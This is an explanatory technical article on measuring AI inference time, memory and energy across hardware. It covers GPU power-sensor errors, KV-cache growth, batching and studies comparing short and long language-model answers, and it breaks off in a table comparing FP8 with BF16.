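# Measuring the time, memory and energy that AI systems use as tasks grow, and comparing the results across hardware

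## Time, memory and energy: what is measured and in what units

Running an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes processing time, computer memory and electricity. Engineers measure all three to choose between systems and to decide how many machines they need, while researchers and regulators measure them to estimate how much energy AI uses. All of them want to know how consumption rises with longer documents, longer answers and more simultaneous users. They also want to compare results from different machines, which is much harder.

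Most of the work described here is about inference (using a model after it has been trained) with language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of one. The model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and runs on accelerators, which are chips built for parallel arithmetic, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs).

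*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the energy that AI tasks use. The estimates for a single chatbot answer differ by about a hundredfold. Bahi attributes most of this spread to differences in which parts of the system studies count and what they treat as one unit of work, choices they often leave unstated.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, in watts. Energy is the total amount it uses, in joules. One watt is one joule per second, so energy is power multiplied by time. A chip that draws a steady 500 watts for ten seconds uses 5,000 joules. Most published figures on AI use a larger unit, the watt-hour, which is 3,600 joules, so the chip in this example uses about 1.4 watt-hours.

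A faster system can use more energy. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that answers in half the time but draws three times the power, and so uses one and a half times the energy. *The Joule Point* (2026) reports measurements of 20 models on four GPUs, in which holding large GPUs below their full rated power cut the energy per inference by 29 to 31 per cent and reduced speed slightly.

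*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates static power, which a chip draws whatever it is doing, from dynamic power, which rises with activity. A chip that uses only 60 per cent of its arithmetic units still draws full static power for the whole run, so it uses more static energy per unit of work. Energy per token, the usual measure of efficiency, therefore depends on how busy the tester kept the machine. Chung and colleagues measure the energy used while the load is steady and divide it by the number of tokens generated in that period. The result can be no more accurate than the power measurement, and the sensors inside graphics chips have faults.

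### Latency, throughput and interactivity

Latency is the time that one user waits, but the word is used for several quantities. Singh and colleagues distinguish four: the time the chip spends on the model's arithmetic alone; that time plus the overhead of starting and synchronising the work; the time from a request's arrival at the server to the reply, including any queueing; and the time the user's own computer records, which also includes network delay. These can differ by a factor of ten for one model on one machine.

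For language models, the time to the first token and the time between later tokens both matter to users. Engineers often report the inverse of the second, called interactivity, which is the number of tokens per second that each user receives. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that runs the InferenceX benchmark, explains that at 50 tokens per second a new token appears every 20 milliseconds. Interactivity leaves out the time to the first token, so a service can score well on it and still be slow to start responding.

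Throughput is the total number of tokens or requests that a machine completes per second for all its users. It matters most to whoever pays for the machine, since the hourly cost of a GPU divided by the tokens it writes in an hour is the cost of a token. Testers often measure throughput by saturated serving, in which they keep a constant queue of requests so the machine always has work. Real requests arrive irregularly, and they have to wait when the machine is close to full load. In the simplest queueing model, which Singh and colleagues use as a first approximation, the average response time is the service time divided by the fraction of time the machine is idle. A machine busy half the time takes twice the service time to respond, and one busy 95 per cent of the time takes twenty times the service time. Throughput measured with a full queue may therefore be a poor guide to what the same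 machine can sustain when users expect prompt replies.

### How a language model answers a request

The work has two phases. In prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones.

The dependence runs through an operation known as attention, in which the model weighs every earlier token against the current one. For this it needs two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value, at every layer of the model. Recomputing them at each step would waste a great deal of arithmetic, so the software stores them in the KV cache. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size, which for each token of text is:

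*cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per value*

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Heads are parallel copies of the attention operation within a layer, and head size is how many numbers each one stores. The last factor depends on the number format and is two bytes in BF16 and one byte in FP8. The size of the whole cache is the result multiplied by the length of the text and the number of requests in progress.

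The cache thus grows in proportion to the length of the text, and long texts fill the accelerator's memory. For some models, the cache of one long text is larger than the weights. Models with similar numbers of parameters can have caches that grow at different rates. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B are close to the same size, but by Patel and Singh's figures, 4,000 tokens take up 2.1 gigabytes (GB) of cache in Llama 2 7B and 0.54 GB in Mistral 7B, because groups of heads in Mistral share their keys and values. The memory left after loading the weights limits how many requests fit at once, and doubling the length of every text halves that limit.

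How many requests fit matters because accelerators work best on batches. *GPU-to-Grid* (2026) has a plain description: a number of requests run together on the GPU, and when the whole batch has finished a step, each request gets one new token. The gain comes mostly from memory traffic. At every step the chip has to read the weights, and one reading serves the entire batch, whereas each request needs its own cache. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *RoofLang*, write the data read per token as

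*(weights + batch size × cache per request) ÷ batch size*

Mistral 7B has 14.6 GB of weights. When each request contains 4,000 tokens of text, processing one request alone requires reading about 15.1 GB from memory for every token written. In a batch of 32, this falls to just under 1 GB per token, and more than half of that is cache, which larger batches would not reduce.

Larger batches make each step take longer, so every user's text arrives more slowly. In tests by Chung and colleagues, larger batches raised latency, power draw and throughput, and cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. A tester who runs one request at a time will therefore measure several times more energy per token than a busy service uses with the same model and chip.

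### Compute-bound and memory-bound work

Makers advertise accelerators by peak arithmetic speed, in FLOP/s. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, and a TFLOP/s is a trillion of them per second. A chip reaches its peak only if numbers arrive from memory fast enough. Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, a paper of 2009, put this into a rule that chip designers still use:

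*attainable speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)*

The roofline model estimates a program's maximum speed as the smaller of two numbers, the hardware's peak arithmetic rate and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the program's operations per byte. Bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second, and operations per byte is how much arithmetic the program does on each byte it fetches. If the peak arithmetic rate is smaller, the work is compute-bound, and only faster arithmetic would help. If the other number is smaller, the work is memory-bound, and the arithmetic units are idle part of the time. The model is named for its graph, in which a slope meets a flat top like the edge of a roof.

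Prefill is usually compute-bound, since the chip applies each weight it fetches to many prompt tokens at once. Decode is usually memory-bound. With a single request, the chip uses each weight for about two operations per token and then has to fetch it again for the next token, so in FP8 it does roughly two operations per byte fetched. On Nvidia's H100 GPU, that limits decode to less than half a per cent of peak speed.

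*Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) compares the data sheets of Nvidia's H100 and H20, a chip made for export. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed but somewhat faster memory. Liu calculates that decode for a large model, with a batch of 64 requests, does about 11 operations per byte. Applying the rule to that figure, and to a prefill-like load of 600 operations per byte chosen for illustration, gives the following limits.

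| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed in FP8 (TFLOP/s) | 296 | 1,979 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.00 | 3.35 |
| Limit at 11 operations per byte (TFLOP/s) | 44 | 37 |
| Limit at 600 operations per byte (TFLOP/s) | 296 | 1,979 |

In decode, the chip with far fewer FLOP/s is about 19 per cent faster, exactly the ratio of the two memory speeds. In prefill, it is slower by a factor of nearly seven. The two chips are equally fast at about 88 operations per byte. These comparisons use upper limits on speed, which real machines don't reach. When Liu tested H20s, the memory delivered 81 per cent of its advertised bandwidth. The example also leaves out the traffic between chips, which is needed because a model of this size does not fit on one.

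The H200 has the same peak FLOP/s as its predecessor, the H100, but more and faster memory. For the model Llama 3.3 70B, SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200* lists 79 per cent more throughput for the H200 when each user receives 38 tokens per second, and 115 per cent more at 58 tokens per second. The H200's memory bandwidth is about 43 per cent higher, which would not account for these gains alone. Its larger memory also leaves more room for caches, and so allows larger batches, which probably explains much of the rest.

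Energy use also depends on memory traffic. Patel and Singh cite estimates for an older generation of chips in which fetching one number from external memory took on the order of a thousand times the energy of an arithmetic operation on it. A model's FLOP count is a popular proxy for measured time or energy because it is easy to calculate and the same on every machine, but it leaves out memory traffic, which often determines both.

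### Growth and constant factors

The resources a program uses can grow in proportion to the length of its input (linear growth) or with the square of the length (quadratic growth), so that doubling the input quadruples them. Standard attention is quadratic because it compares every token with every earlier one, while most of the other arithmetic in a language model is linear. The total for a prompt of *n* tokens is therefore roughly *a·n + b·n²*. The linear term dominates on short prompts, but the quadratic term overtakes it on prompts of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

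The model's design determines the form of this expression, while the constants *a* and *b* depend on the chip and its software and can vary widely. Singh and colleagues cite tests of the image-recognition model ResNet-152 on one small Nvidia computer, where the time per image ranged from 2.3 to 285 milliseconds across five software frameworks. In *A2Optimizer*, Lee, Jeun and colleagues (2026) mention a case in which software changes alone raised the throughput of the language model DeepSeek-R1 fourteenfold on the same GPUs.

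Constants of this size can hide the growth until inputs are long. Suppose one design takes 10·*n* units of time to process *n* tokens and another takes 0.01·*n²*. The quadratic design is faster below 1,000 tokens, and if better software made it five times faster, the crossing point would move to 5,000. A test that uses only inputs below the crossing point will rank the two designs in the wrong order for inputs above it. Idle capacity on a chip can also make processing time grow more slowly. Singh and colleagues describe prefill time as growing less than proportionally with prompt length, which is hard to reconcile with quadratic attention unless the prompts are short enough to leave part of the chip unused.

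### What was counted, and under what load

The measurement boundary is the list of parts whose energy a study counts. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes four: the active accelerators, the host computer's processor and memory, idle machines kept in reserve, and the building's overhead, mainly cooling and power conversion. Bahi's database has a fifth entry, for the energy used to make the hardware. Singh and colleagues estimate that a whole server typically draws 1.5 to 2.5 times the power of its accelerator, so two laboratories can correctly report quite different figures for the same test if one measures the server and the other only the accelerator.

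An operating point is the load and response speed at which someone took a measurement. Testers usually set it through concurrency, the number of requests they keep open at once. Raising concurrency increases throughput and lowers interactivity, so each setting gives a different operating point. These points also depend on the serving configuration, which is the model together with its number format, software, batch limits and machine.

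Suppose one configuration writes 1,000 tokens per second in total and gives each user 20, a second writes 600 and gives each user 50, and a third writes 500 and gives each user 40. The third is worse than the second on both measures, while the choice between the first two depends on how fast users need their text. The first two are on the Pareto frontier, the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on both measures. SemiAnalysis' *Pareto frontier* adds that comparing arbitrary single points can mislead, and SemiAnalysis' benchmark instead compares chips at equal interactivity (tokens per second per user).

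### The question behind the cases

When two measurements differ, part of the difference comes from the AI system, such as how its resource use grows with the input, how much cache it needs and how long its answers are. The rest comes from the machine and the test, including the chip's memory, the software version, the batch size and the measurement boundary. Singh and colleagues compare numbers literally only when they come from the same paper or when the workloads, hardware, software, batching and definitions all match. This rule is safe, but it excludes most of the comparisons that buyers and regulators want to make. The cases that follow are attempts to allow more comparisons by correcting the instrument, holding the test conditions fixed or stating them in full. For each case, the question is which differences come from the AI system and which come from the machine and the test.

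## The power sensor inside a graphics chip

Most energy figures for AI begin with a graphics card's reading of its own power. On Nvidia's cards, small resistors sit in the supply lines, and the voltage across each one shows the current flowing through it. Nvidia's command-line program nvidia-smi reports the card's power in watts. Researchers can estimate the energy used by recording these readings at short intervals, multiplying each by the length of its interval and adding the results. Many studies rely on this method because it needs no extra equipment.

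In *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), Yang, Adamek and Armour at Oxford tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs to see how far their power readings can be trusted. The GPUs came from every generation that has a power reading, whereas earlier checks had covered only a few models, most of them old. They later published the study at SC24, a supercomputing conference.

### How the Oxford group tested the sensor

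The group had physical access to about 20 of the cards and attached an external meter to these, which measures the power supplied to the card independently of the card's own sensor. They wrote a small program that loads the GPU with repeated simple arithmetic. The number of repetitions determines how long the GPU works, and the share of its processors in use determines how much power it draws. The program alternates work with pauses, so the power switches between a high and a low level at a rhythm the tester chooses.

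The first experiment found that the power reading from nvidia-smi changes only about every 20 milliseconds (ms) on the older V100 and every 100 ms on the A100, however often a user queries it. In the second experiment, the group raised the power in a single step and recorded how long the reading took to catch up.

The third experiment measured how much time each reading covers. The group set the load to repeat a cycle of high and low power about every 100 ms, the same interval at which the reading changes. A reading that averaged the whole interval would always include one full cycle and stay flat at the level halfway between. The readings stayed flat on the RTX 3090, a consumer card, but swung up and down on the A100, which meant that each A100 reading covered less than the full interval. The group then simulated a sensor with an adjustable averaging window and changed the window until the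 simulated readings matched the real ones. The best match for the A100 was 25 ms. The H100's instantaneous reading has the same window.

### What a 25 ms window misses

On these two chips, the sensor gives a new reading every 100 ms, but each reading reflects only 25 ms of activity and leaves out the other 75 ms.

Suppose a load draws 700 watts for 25 ms, then 200 watts for 75 ms, and repeats. Its average power is

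*(700 × 25 + 200 × 75) ÷ 100 = 325 watts*

nvidia-smi reports 700 watts if the window coincides with the burst and 200 if it falls between bursts. As long as the load stays in step with the sensor, the same error recurs at every update, so over ten seconds the tester records 7,000 or 2,000 joules when the card used 3,250. Two runs of the same test can give different results because the timing of the window depends on when the machine started up, which users can neither see nor change.

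The errors average out if the alignment between the load and the sensor keeps shifting. In this example, half of the possible alignments miss the burst completely and give 200 watts. The other half catch some or all of it and give 450 watts on average, so the mean over all alignments is the correct 325 watts. A tester needs readings at many different alignments; more readings at the same one do not help. When the Oxford group ran a load that repeated every 100 ms on the A100, the standard deviation of the error reached 30 per cent.

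This problem may affect power measurements of language models, because a decode step often lasts a few tens of milliseconds and the chip's power can vary within and between steps.

By default, nvidia-smi on the H100 shows power averaged over the last second. The Oxford group describes this as a running average of the instantaneous readings. If the chip computes it that way, the average has the same gaps as those readings.

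### Errors in scale and timing

Nvidia's documentation gave the accuracy of the reading as plus or minus 5 watts, but the Oxford group found an error of roughly plus or minus 5 per cent, or 35 watts on a 700-watt card. The likely cause is the resistors, whose actual values differ slightly from their nominal ones. The error followed no pattern by model or manufacturer, but for any single card it was almost perfectly proportional to the power. A researcher can therefore compare two programs on one card with some confidence. If one card reads 5 per cent high and another reads 5 per cent low, their readings would differ by about 10 per cent at the same true power.

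The one-second average causes another error. After a load begins, the reading takes a full second to climb to the right level, so for a program that finishes in a fifth of a second, it mostly reflects what the card was doing beforehand. Nvidia also changed the averaging period between versions of its driver, the software that connects the card to the operating system. On consumer and workstation cards of the Ampere and Ada generations, the standard reading was a one-second average until March 2023. Driver version 530 changed it to a 100 ms average, and a later version restored the one-second average and offered the 100 ms average as a separate option. Two laboratories running the same programs on identical cards could therefore record different power curves if only one had updated its driver.

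### The corrections and the error left over

The group ran nine programs, including matrix arithmetic, image compression and three neural networks from the MLPerf benchmark, to see how these faults affect ordinary measurements. When they ran each program once and used the uncorrected readings, the measured energy was wrong by 39 per cent on average and by up to 70 per cent.

Their remedy is to run the program 32 times in a row, or for at least five seconds. On cards with a short window, the tester also inserts eight pauses (25 ms each on the A100), which shift the work relative to the window so that successive readings cover different parts of the work. The tester repeats the procedure four times with random delays in between, then discards the readings from the start of the run, when the reported power is still rising, and shifts the rest earlier to line them up with the work that caused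 them.

These steps reduced the average error to 4.9 per cent. The remaining error matched each card's scale error, so the corrections had removed nearly all the timing errors. Measuring a card's scale error requires an external meter. The procedure also works only if the tester can repeat the work at will, which is easy for a benchmark but not for a live service whose requests arrive irregularly.

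### The cumulative counter and tests of newer chips

Many Nvidia GPUs also keep a running total of the energy they have used. A program reads the total before and after the work and subtracts, so it doesn't need frequent readings. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, followed 208 H100s for four weeks at one reading per minute. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the counter as its main measure because power averaged over a second is too coarse to measure short stretches of decode.

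*Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that the counter is present on data-centre cards and on server cards of the Blackwell generation, the one after the H100's, but absent from workstation and consumer cards, including the Ampere cards its authors owned. The paper's software records the source of every energy figure and never accepts a zero as a measurement.

A running total of energy is also no more accurate than the sensor that feeds it. *MelT* (2026), a study of audio processing, compared this total with sampled power multiplied by time and found that they agreed within 1 per cent. But both figures come from the same card, so both could be 5 per cent too high and still agree.

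*Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues, 2025) compared nvidia-smi with a calibrated laboratory meter connected to a server with four H100s. The researchers trained 500 image-recognition models on one of the H100s and requested a reading from nvidia-smi ten times a second. The two energy measurements had a correlation of 0.99 over complete training runs, but only 0.64 over single passes through the training data, which took about 12 seconds each. In 39 per cent of these passes, nvidia-smi returned ten samples or fewer instead of more than a hundred. The correlation for single passes rose to 0.99 when the researchers switched to NVML, the Nvidia software library that underlies nvidia-smi.

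This fault is in the program that fetches the readings, while the one the Oxford group found is in the readings themselves. A high correlation also does not rule out a constant bias. Over complete runs, nvidia-smi still recorded less energy than the meter. The median gap was 8.3 watt-hours, and the median run used 67. Some of that gap may come from error in the reference figure, because the meter measured the whole server and the researchers had to subtract an estimate for everything except the GPU.

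van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues (2025), in *PowerSensor3*, built an inexpensive meter that takes 20,000 readings a second and compared it with the sensors on two newer cards. On Nvidia's RTX 4000 Ada, the instantaneous reading was roughly right but missed brief dips in power, and the one-second average was useless for a program lasting about two seconds. On AMD's W7700, the card's own readings closely matched the meter.

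The slow and averaged readings therefore remain on newer Nvidia cards. The more serious fault, that the sensor misses 75 per cent of the running time, also seems to persist on the chips that have it, since the A100's measurement window stayed at 25 ms under every driver version the Oxford group tried. The GH200 combines an H100-generation GPU with a central processor (CPU), and its sensors covered even less of the time in the group's tests, with windows of 20 ms in every 100 ms for the GPU and 10 ms for the CPU.

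There is less evidence about the sensors on Blackwell chips, because researchers tend to use them without re-examining them. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reads the cumulative counters of two Blackwell server cards. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) still adds up nvidia-smi samples, and takes only one per second on its second machine. That rate does little harm during a long, steady run, but would measure a single short answer poorly.

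### What each reading includes

Even a perfect sensor measures only the parts connected to it. The table shows what the common readings cover. It draws on NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi, the online guide to power sensors *HPC HW POWER MONITORING*, and the tests in *MelT* and by van der Vlugt and colleagues. RAPL is Intel's set of energy counters for its processors, Jetson is NVIDIA's line of small computers for robots and other devices, and powermetrics is Apple's monitoring tool.

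| Reading | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia board power | GPU, its memory, the rest of the card | Host computer |
| Nvidia module power | GPU, CPU and other parts of a combined package | Rest of the server |
| Intel RAPL, package counter | Processor cores, caches, memory controller | Memory chips, which have their own counter on servers only |
| Jetson's built-in sensor | The module with the processor and GPU | The carrier board it plugs into |
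| Apple powermetrics, GPU figure | GPU | CPU cores, rest of the machine |

The label on a power reading does not always show which components the reading includes. On the GH200, the Oxford group found that nvidia-smi's instantaneous "GPU" power rose when only the CPU was working, so it evidently included both. The average reading included only the GPU.

*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) shows how much the choice of power reading can change a hardware comparison. It compares the energy used to run the same models on the GB10, the combined chip in Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computer, and on the RTX PRO 6000, a separate graphics card. The GB10 used 0.61 times as much energy as the card according to its GPU counter, and 1.03 times as much according to its package counter. Both counters can be correct, but neither covers the same components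 as the card's board reading. The GPU counter leaves out the GB10's memory, while the card's reading includes its own memory, so the first comparison favours the GB10. The package counter includes CPU cores, while the card's reading excludes its host computer's CPU, so the second comparison somewhat disadvantages the GB10. The choice matters less on the GH200, because the whole module used only 12.5 per cent more than the GPU and its memory.

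Converting every device's readings into the same unit does not solve this problem. *HoliBench* (Chakrabarti, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) read seven kinds of device through four interfaces and subtracted each device's idle power to make the results comparable. It reports that one image-interpreting model used 31.2 joules per answer on an RTX A5000 card and 14.7 on a Jetson. Subtracting idle power removes the constant draw of parts that only some sensors include. It cannot account for unmeasured parts whose power rises with the load, such as the host processor, and it discards static power that the owner still pays for. The paper cites each model's stable accuracy across devices as evidence that the measurements are comparable, but stable accuracy does not show that the power readings are.

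Server parts without their own sensors can use a lot of power. When Kocher and colleagues left their four-GPU machine idle, the external meter showed 783 watts more than the combined processor, memory and GPU readings. The gap grew to 941 watts under a stress test of the processor and memory. Fans, power supplies, voltage converters and drives contribute to such a gap.

### Zeus and CodeCarbon

Most researchers read these counters through ready-made software. One example is Zeus, a library that You, Chung and Chowdhury introduced in 2023. It measures energy by taking the difference between two readings of Nvidia's cumulative counter, or by adding up power samples over time if the card has no such counter. It can also read the processor's energy use through RAPL. Its totals leave out parts that have no sensor, because it does not estimate their energy use.

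CodeCarbon estimates carbon emissions from the combined energy use of the GPU, processor and memory. Kocher and colleagues, who tested version 2.4.1, report that it takes the GPU's energy from NVML and the processor's from RAPL, and assumes that memory draws 3 watts for every 8 GB installed. It then multiplies the sum by a factor for the building's overhead and by the carbon intensity of the local electricity grid.

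On their server, which had 2,000 GB of memory installed, CodeCarbon's rule assigned 750 watts to memory that actually drew 12. This overestimate largely offset the power CodeCarbon left out for fans, power supplies and other unmeasured parts, so its total before the building factor was 10.3 per cent below the meter's. On a server with 256 GB, the same rule gives 96 watts, which would offset much less of the missing power, so the 10.3 per cent cannot be used as a general correction for CodeCarbon.

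Kocher and colleagues suggest replacing the memory rule with two measurements of the particular server, one when it is idle and one under heavy load, using the power sensor that most servers have on their main board. On their machine, the resulting estimates ranged from 8.9 per cent too low to 3.6 per cent too high. Calibrating with a load closer to the real work reduced the maximum error to 6.6 per cent. A laboratory without such a server can check its software against an ordinary energy meter. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (2025) describes a set-up in which a camera photographs the meter's display before and after each experiment and image-recognition software reads the digits.

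## One language model on short and long answers

The ML.ENERGY group at the University of Michigan measures the energy that AI models use on busy servers. Its January 2026 study, *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung et al.), covers 46 models, seven tasks and 1,858 configurations on two Nvidia GPUs, the H100 (80 GB of memory) and its successor, the B200 (180 GB). Three of the tasks involve only text (chat, graduate-level science problems and code completion), two add images or video to the prompt, and two generate images or video.

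In one comparison, the same model on the same chip used 23 times as much energy to answer a science problem as to reply to a chat message. The science answers were 11 times as long, and the remaining factor of about two comes from the way long answers fill the chip's memory.

### How the group measures a busy server

A busy server works on many requests at once, and they start and finish at different times, so no meter can show how much energy each one used. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, describe how the group gets round this. The researchers send a whole set of requests at once to vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, and set a maximum batch size. The batch fills up and then stays at its maximum, because vLLM starts a new request from the queue whenever one finishes. It shrinks again when the queue runs out. The period at the maximum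 is the steady state, and the energy for one answer is

*(energy used in the steady state ÷ tokens written in the steady state) × average tokens per answer*

The energy figure comes from Zeus, the group's own measurement library. It includes the energy used to prefill every request that joins the batch during the steady state, and the formula divides the total by the number of tokens generated. Two tasks with answers of the same length would therefore differ in energy per token if one had longer prompts.

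The group prefers to report energy per answer because models differ in the length of their answers. In the 2025 tests, Mistral Large's answers were on average 36 per cent longer than those of Mixtral 8×7B.

The group says it measured only the GPUs' energy use because GPUs account for 50 to 70 per cent of a data centre's power, the same GPU model is used in many otherwise different servers, and software can read a GPU's energy use without extra equipment. If the 50 to 70 per cent share holds, the whole data centre uses 1.4 to 2 times the energy in the group's figures. The method also leaves out quiet periods, when a real service has too few requests to fill its batches, so the results describe a server at its most efficient.

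Many earlier energy estimates came from multiplying a chip's maximum rated power by the running time. The group compared this method with its own measurements and found that it nearly always overestimated energy use. The largest error was for a small coding model on the H100, where the estimate was 4.1 times too high.

### 627 tokens against 7,035

Qwen 3 32B is a language model from Alibaba with 32.8 billion parameters. It can answer directly or write out its reasoning first, and users can switch between the two modes as described in Qwen's model card. Chung and colleagues ran it on one B200, using direct answers for the chat task and reasoning for the science problems.

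| | Conversation | Problem solving | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer (tokens) | 627 | 7,035 | 11 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 | 0.25 |
| Energy per token at the largest batch (J) | 0.151 | 0.312 | 2.1 |
| Energy per token at batch 128 (J) | 0.209 | 0.312 | 1.5 |
| Energy per answer (J) | 95 | 2,192 | 23 |

The energy per answer is the number of tokens multiplied by the energy per token:

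*conversation: 627 × 0.151 ≈ 95 joules*

*problem solving: 7,035 × 0.312 ≈ 2,190 joules*

The second figure is about 0.6 watt-hours.

The cache formula shows why the largest batch is so much smaller for problem solving. According to the configuration in *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), Qwen 3 32B has 64 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers. In BF16, one token of text therefore takes up

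*2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes*

The model's files on Qwen's download page total 65.5 GB. That leaves at most 114.5 GB of the B200's memory for caches, enough for about 437,000 tokens. At any moment, the answers in a batch are on average about half finished, so a problem-solving answer takes up about 3,500 tokens of cache. About 124 such answers fit, close to the 128 that the group ran. Running 256 would need about twice the available memory.

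For conversation, 512 half-finished replies need only about 160,000 tokens of cache. A batch of 1,024 would need about 320,000, leaving room for roughly 110 prompt tokens per request. If the prompts were longer than that, memory may have limited the batch size for conversation too.

The smaller batch accounts for only part of the difference in energy per token. Cutting the conversation batch from 512 to 128 raised the energy per token by a factor of 1.4, since the chip's static power and each reading of the weights were shared among fewer answers. At the same batch size of 128, problem solving used 1.5 times as much energy per token as conversation, which brings the total difference to a factor of 2.1.

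The factor of 1.5 arises because the chip has to read a longer cache for every token it writes. The estimates below come from the formula for the data read per token, with answers taken as half finished and prompts ignored.

| | Conversation, batch 512 | Conversation, batch 128 | Problem solving, batch 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights read per token (GB) | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Cache read per token (GB) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
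| Total (GB) | 0.21 | 0.59 | 1.43 |
| Measured energy per token (J) | 0.151 | 0.209 | 0.312 |

Each extra gigabyte of memory traffic, whether from weights or cache, goes with another 0.12 to 0.15 joules. Three data points are too few to establish a rule, but they are consistent with memory traffic causing most of the increase in energy.

Once the memory is full, doubling the length of the answers halves the number of requests that fit in a batch and doubles the cache of each request, so the hardware reads twice as much data per token. The energy per answer then includes a term that grows with the square of the answer's length. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the cache size of Llama 3 70B as 42 GB for a single text of 128,000 tokens and 328 GB for one of a million tokens, which is more than four H100s can hold. Some other architectures avoid a growing cache.

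Across all the models on the B200, each at its most efficient setting, the average problem-solving answer used 25 times as much energy as the average conversational reply (4,625 joules against 184) and had 10 times as many tokens. These averages also reflect differences between models, because the two tasks used different sets of them. DeepSeek R1 ran only the science problems, for example, and the Llama and Gemma models ran only the conversations. The Qwen 3 32B comparison uses one model for both tasks, but it changes both the questions and the reasoning mode. To isolate the effect of the mode, a tester would have to ask the model the same questions in both modes.

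If one answer in ten is long and uses 23 times the energy of a short one, a service uses 3.2 times as much energy in total as it would with short answers only. Microsoft's estimate of the ratio is lower. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy Use of AI Inference*, calculate the energy per query from the bottom up for large services. According to Mytton's summary of their results in *Energy use of AI inference*, a billion ordinary queries a day would use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, and about 1.7 if a tenth of them were long, which implies that a long query uses about 14 times as much energy as an ordinary one. The two ratios don't conflict, because they come from different models and answer lengths, and Microsoft's is an estimate while the other is a measurement.

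### Batch size and the end of the curve

Chung and colleagues explain their results by how much memory is available, how busy the chip is, and how much delay the application allows, none of which a final energy figure shows. In their account, larger batches use less energy per token but cause longer delays. Memory capacity and the application's deadline both limit how large the batches can be.

This account fits the batch-size results well. Larger batches cut energy use three- to fivefold, but the savings levelled off at different batch sizes for different models. DeepSeek R1, running on eight B200s, was still becoming more efficient at the largest batch that fitted in memory. Qwen 3 Coder 30B, on one B200, had nearly stopped improving at about 512 requests. More memory would probably reduce DeepSeek R1's energy use but make little difference to Qwen's.

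*TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues) reports a similar pattern on H100s, using a benchmark that also measures the rest of the server. Energy per token fell by a factor of two to three as batch size rose from 32 to 1,024, with the steepest drop before 256. The overall drop may be smaller than the Michigan group found because these tests started at 32, while the Michigan tests included batches as small as 8.

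Cache size can affect a model's energy use more than its number of parameters does. The 2025 benchmark compared two Microsoft models on an A100, Phi-3 Mini with 3.8 billion parameters and Phi-3 Small with 7 billion. Mini was more efficient in small batches, but its cache takes three times as much memory as Small's, so it could not run the larger batches in which Small used less energy.

Setting the maximum batch too high also wastes energy. When the caches outgrow the GPU's memory, vLLM has to remove some requests and restore them later, either by recomputing their caches or by copying them to the host computer's memory and back. In the group's tests with the model Mistral Nemo, energy per answer generally rose as the overload grew, and copying always used less energy than recomputing. However, the comparison counts only GPU energy, so it leaves out the energy that copying uses in the host's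 memory.

### When two chips use less energy than one

Splitting a model across more GPUs at the same batch size nearly always uses more energy, because the chips spend time exchanging data and each has less to do. On the B200, adding GPUs raised the energy per token in every case and shortened the delay in 81 per cent of them. On the H100, it raised the energy per token in 93 per cent of cases and always shortened the delay.

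Running GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on two chips instead of one can save energy. A single H100 could run at most 64 problem-solving requests at once. Two H100s could run 2,048, and their lowest energy per token was 68 per cent below the single chip's. On the B200, one chip already had room for 3,072 requests, and a second only added overhead.

The batch can grow 32-fold when the memory doubles because the weights need storing only once. If the weights and working space take 70 GB, one H100 has 10 GB left for caches and two have 90 GB. GPT OSS 120B also has a small cache. *Memory Inception* (2026) calculates that it takes at most 72 KiB per token (a KiB is 1,024 bytes), against 256 KiB for Qwen 3 32B, so each gigabyte of free memory holds more than three times as much text.

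Memory capacity explains this result almost completely, so a second chip should save energy only if the first had too little free memory to run an efficient batch. The same reasoning applies to Qwen 3 235B. Four B200s used the least energy of any set-up, about 0.4 joules per token, because two could not hold large enough batches.

### FP8 and BF16

FP8 does not always use less energy than BF16, even though it halves the memory that the weights need and GPUs process it faster. Chung and colleagues compared the two formats for the same models at the same batch sizes and found that the result depended on the batch size.

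| Batch size | FP8 used less energy | Median change in energy with FP8 | FP8 was faster | Median change in latency with FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 cases | +30% | 1 of 7 | +7% |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% | 11 of 13 | −12% |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% | 11 of 12 | −11% |

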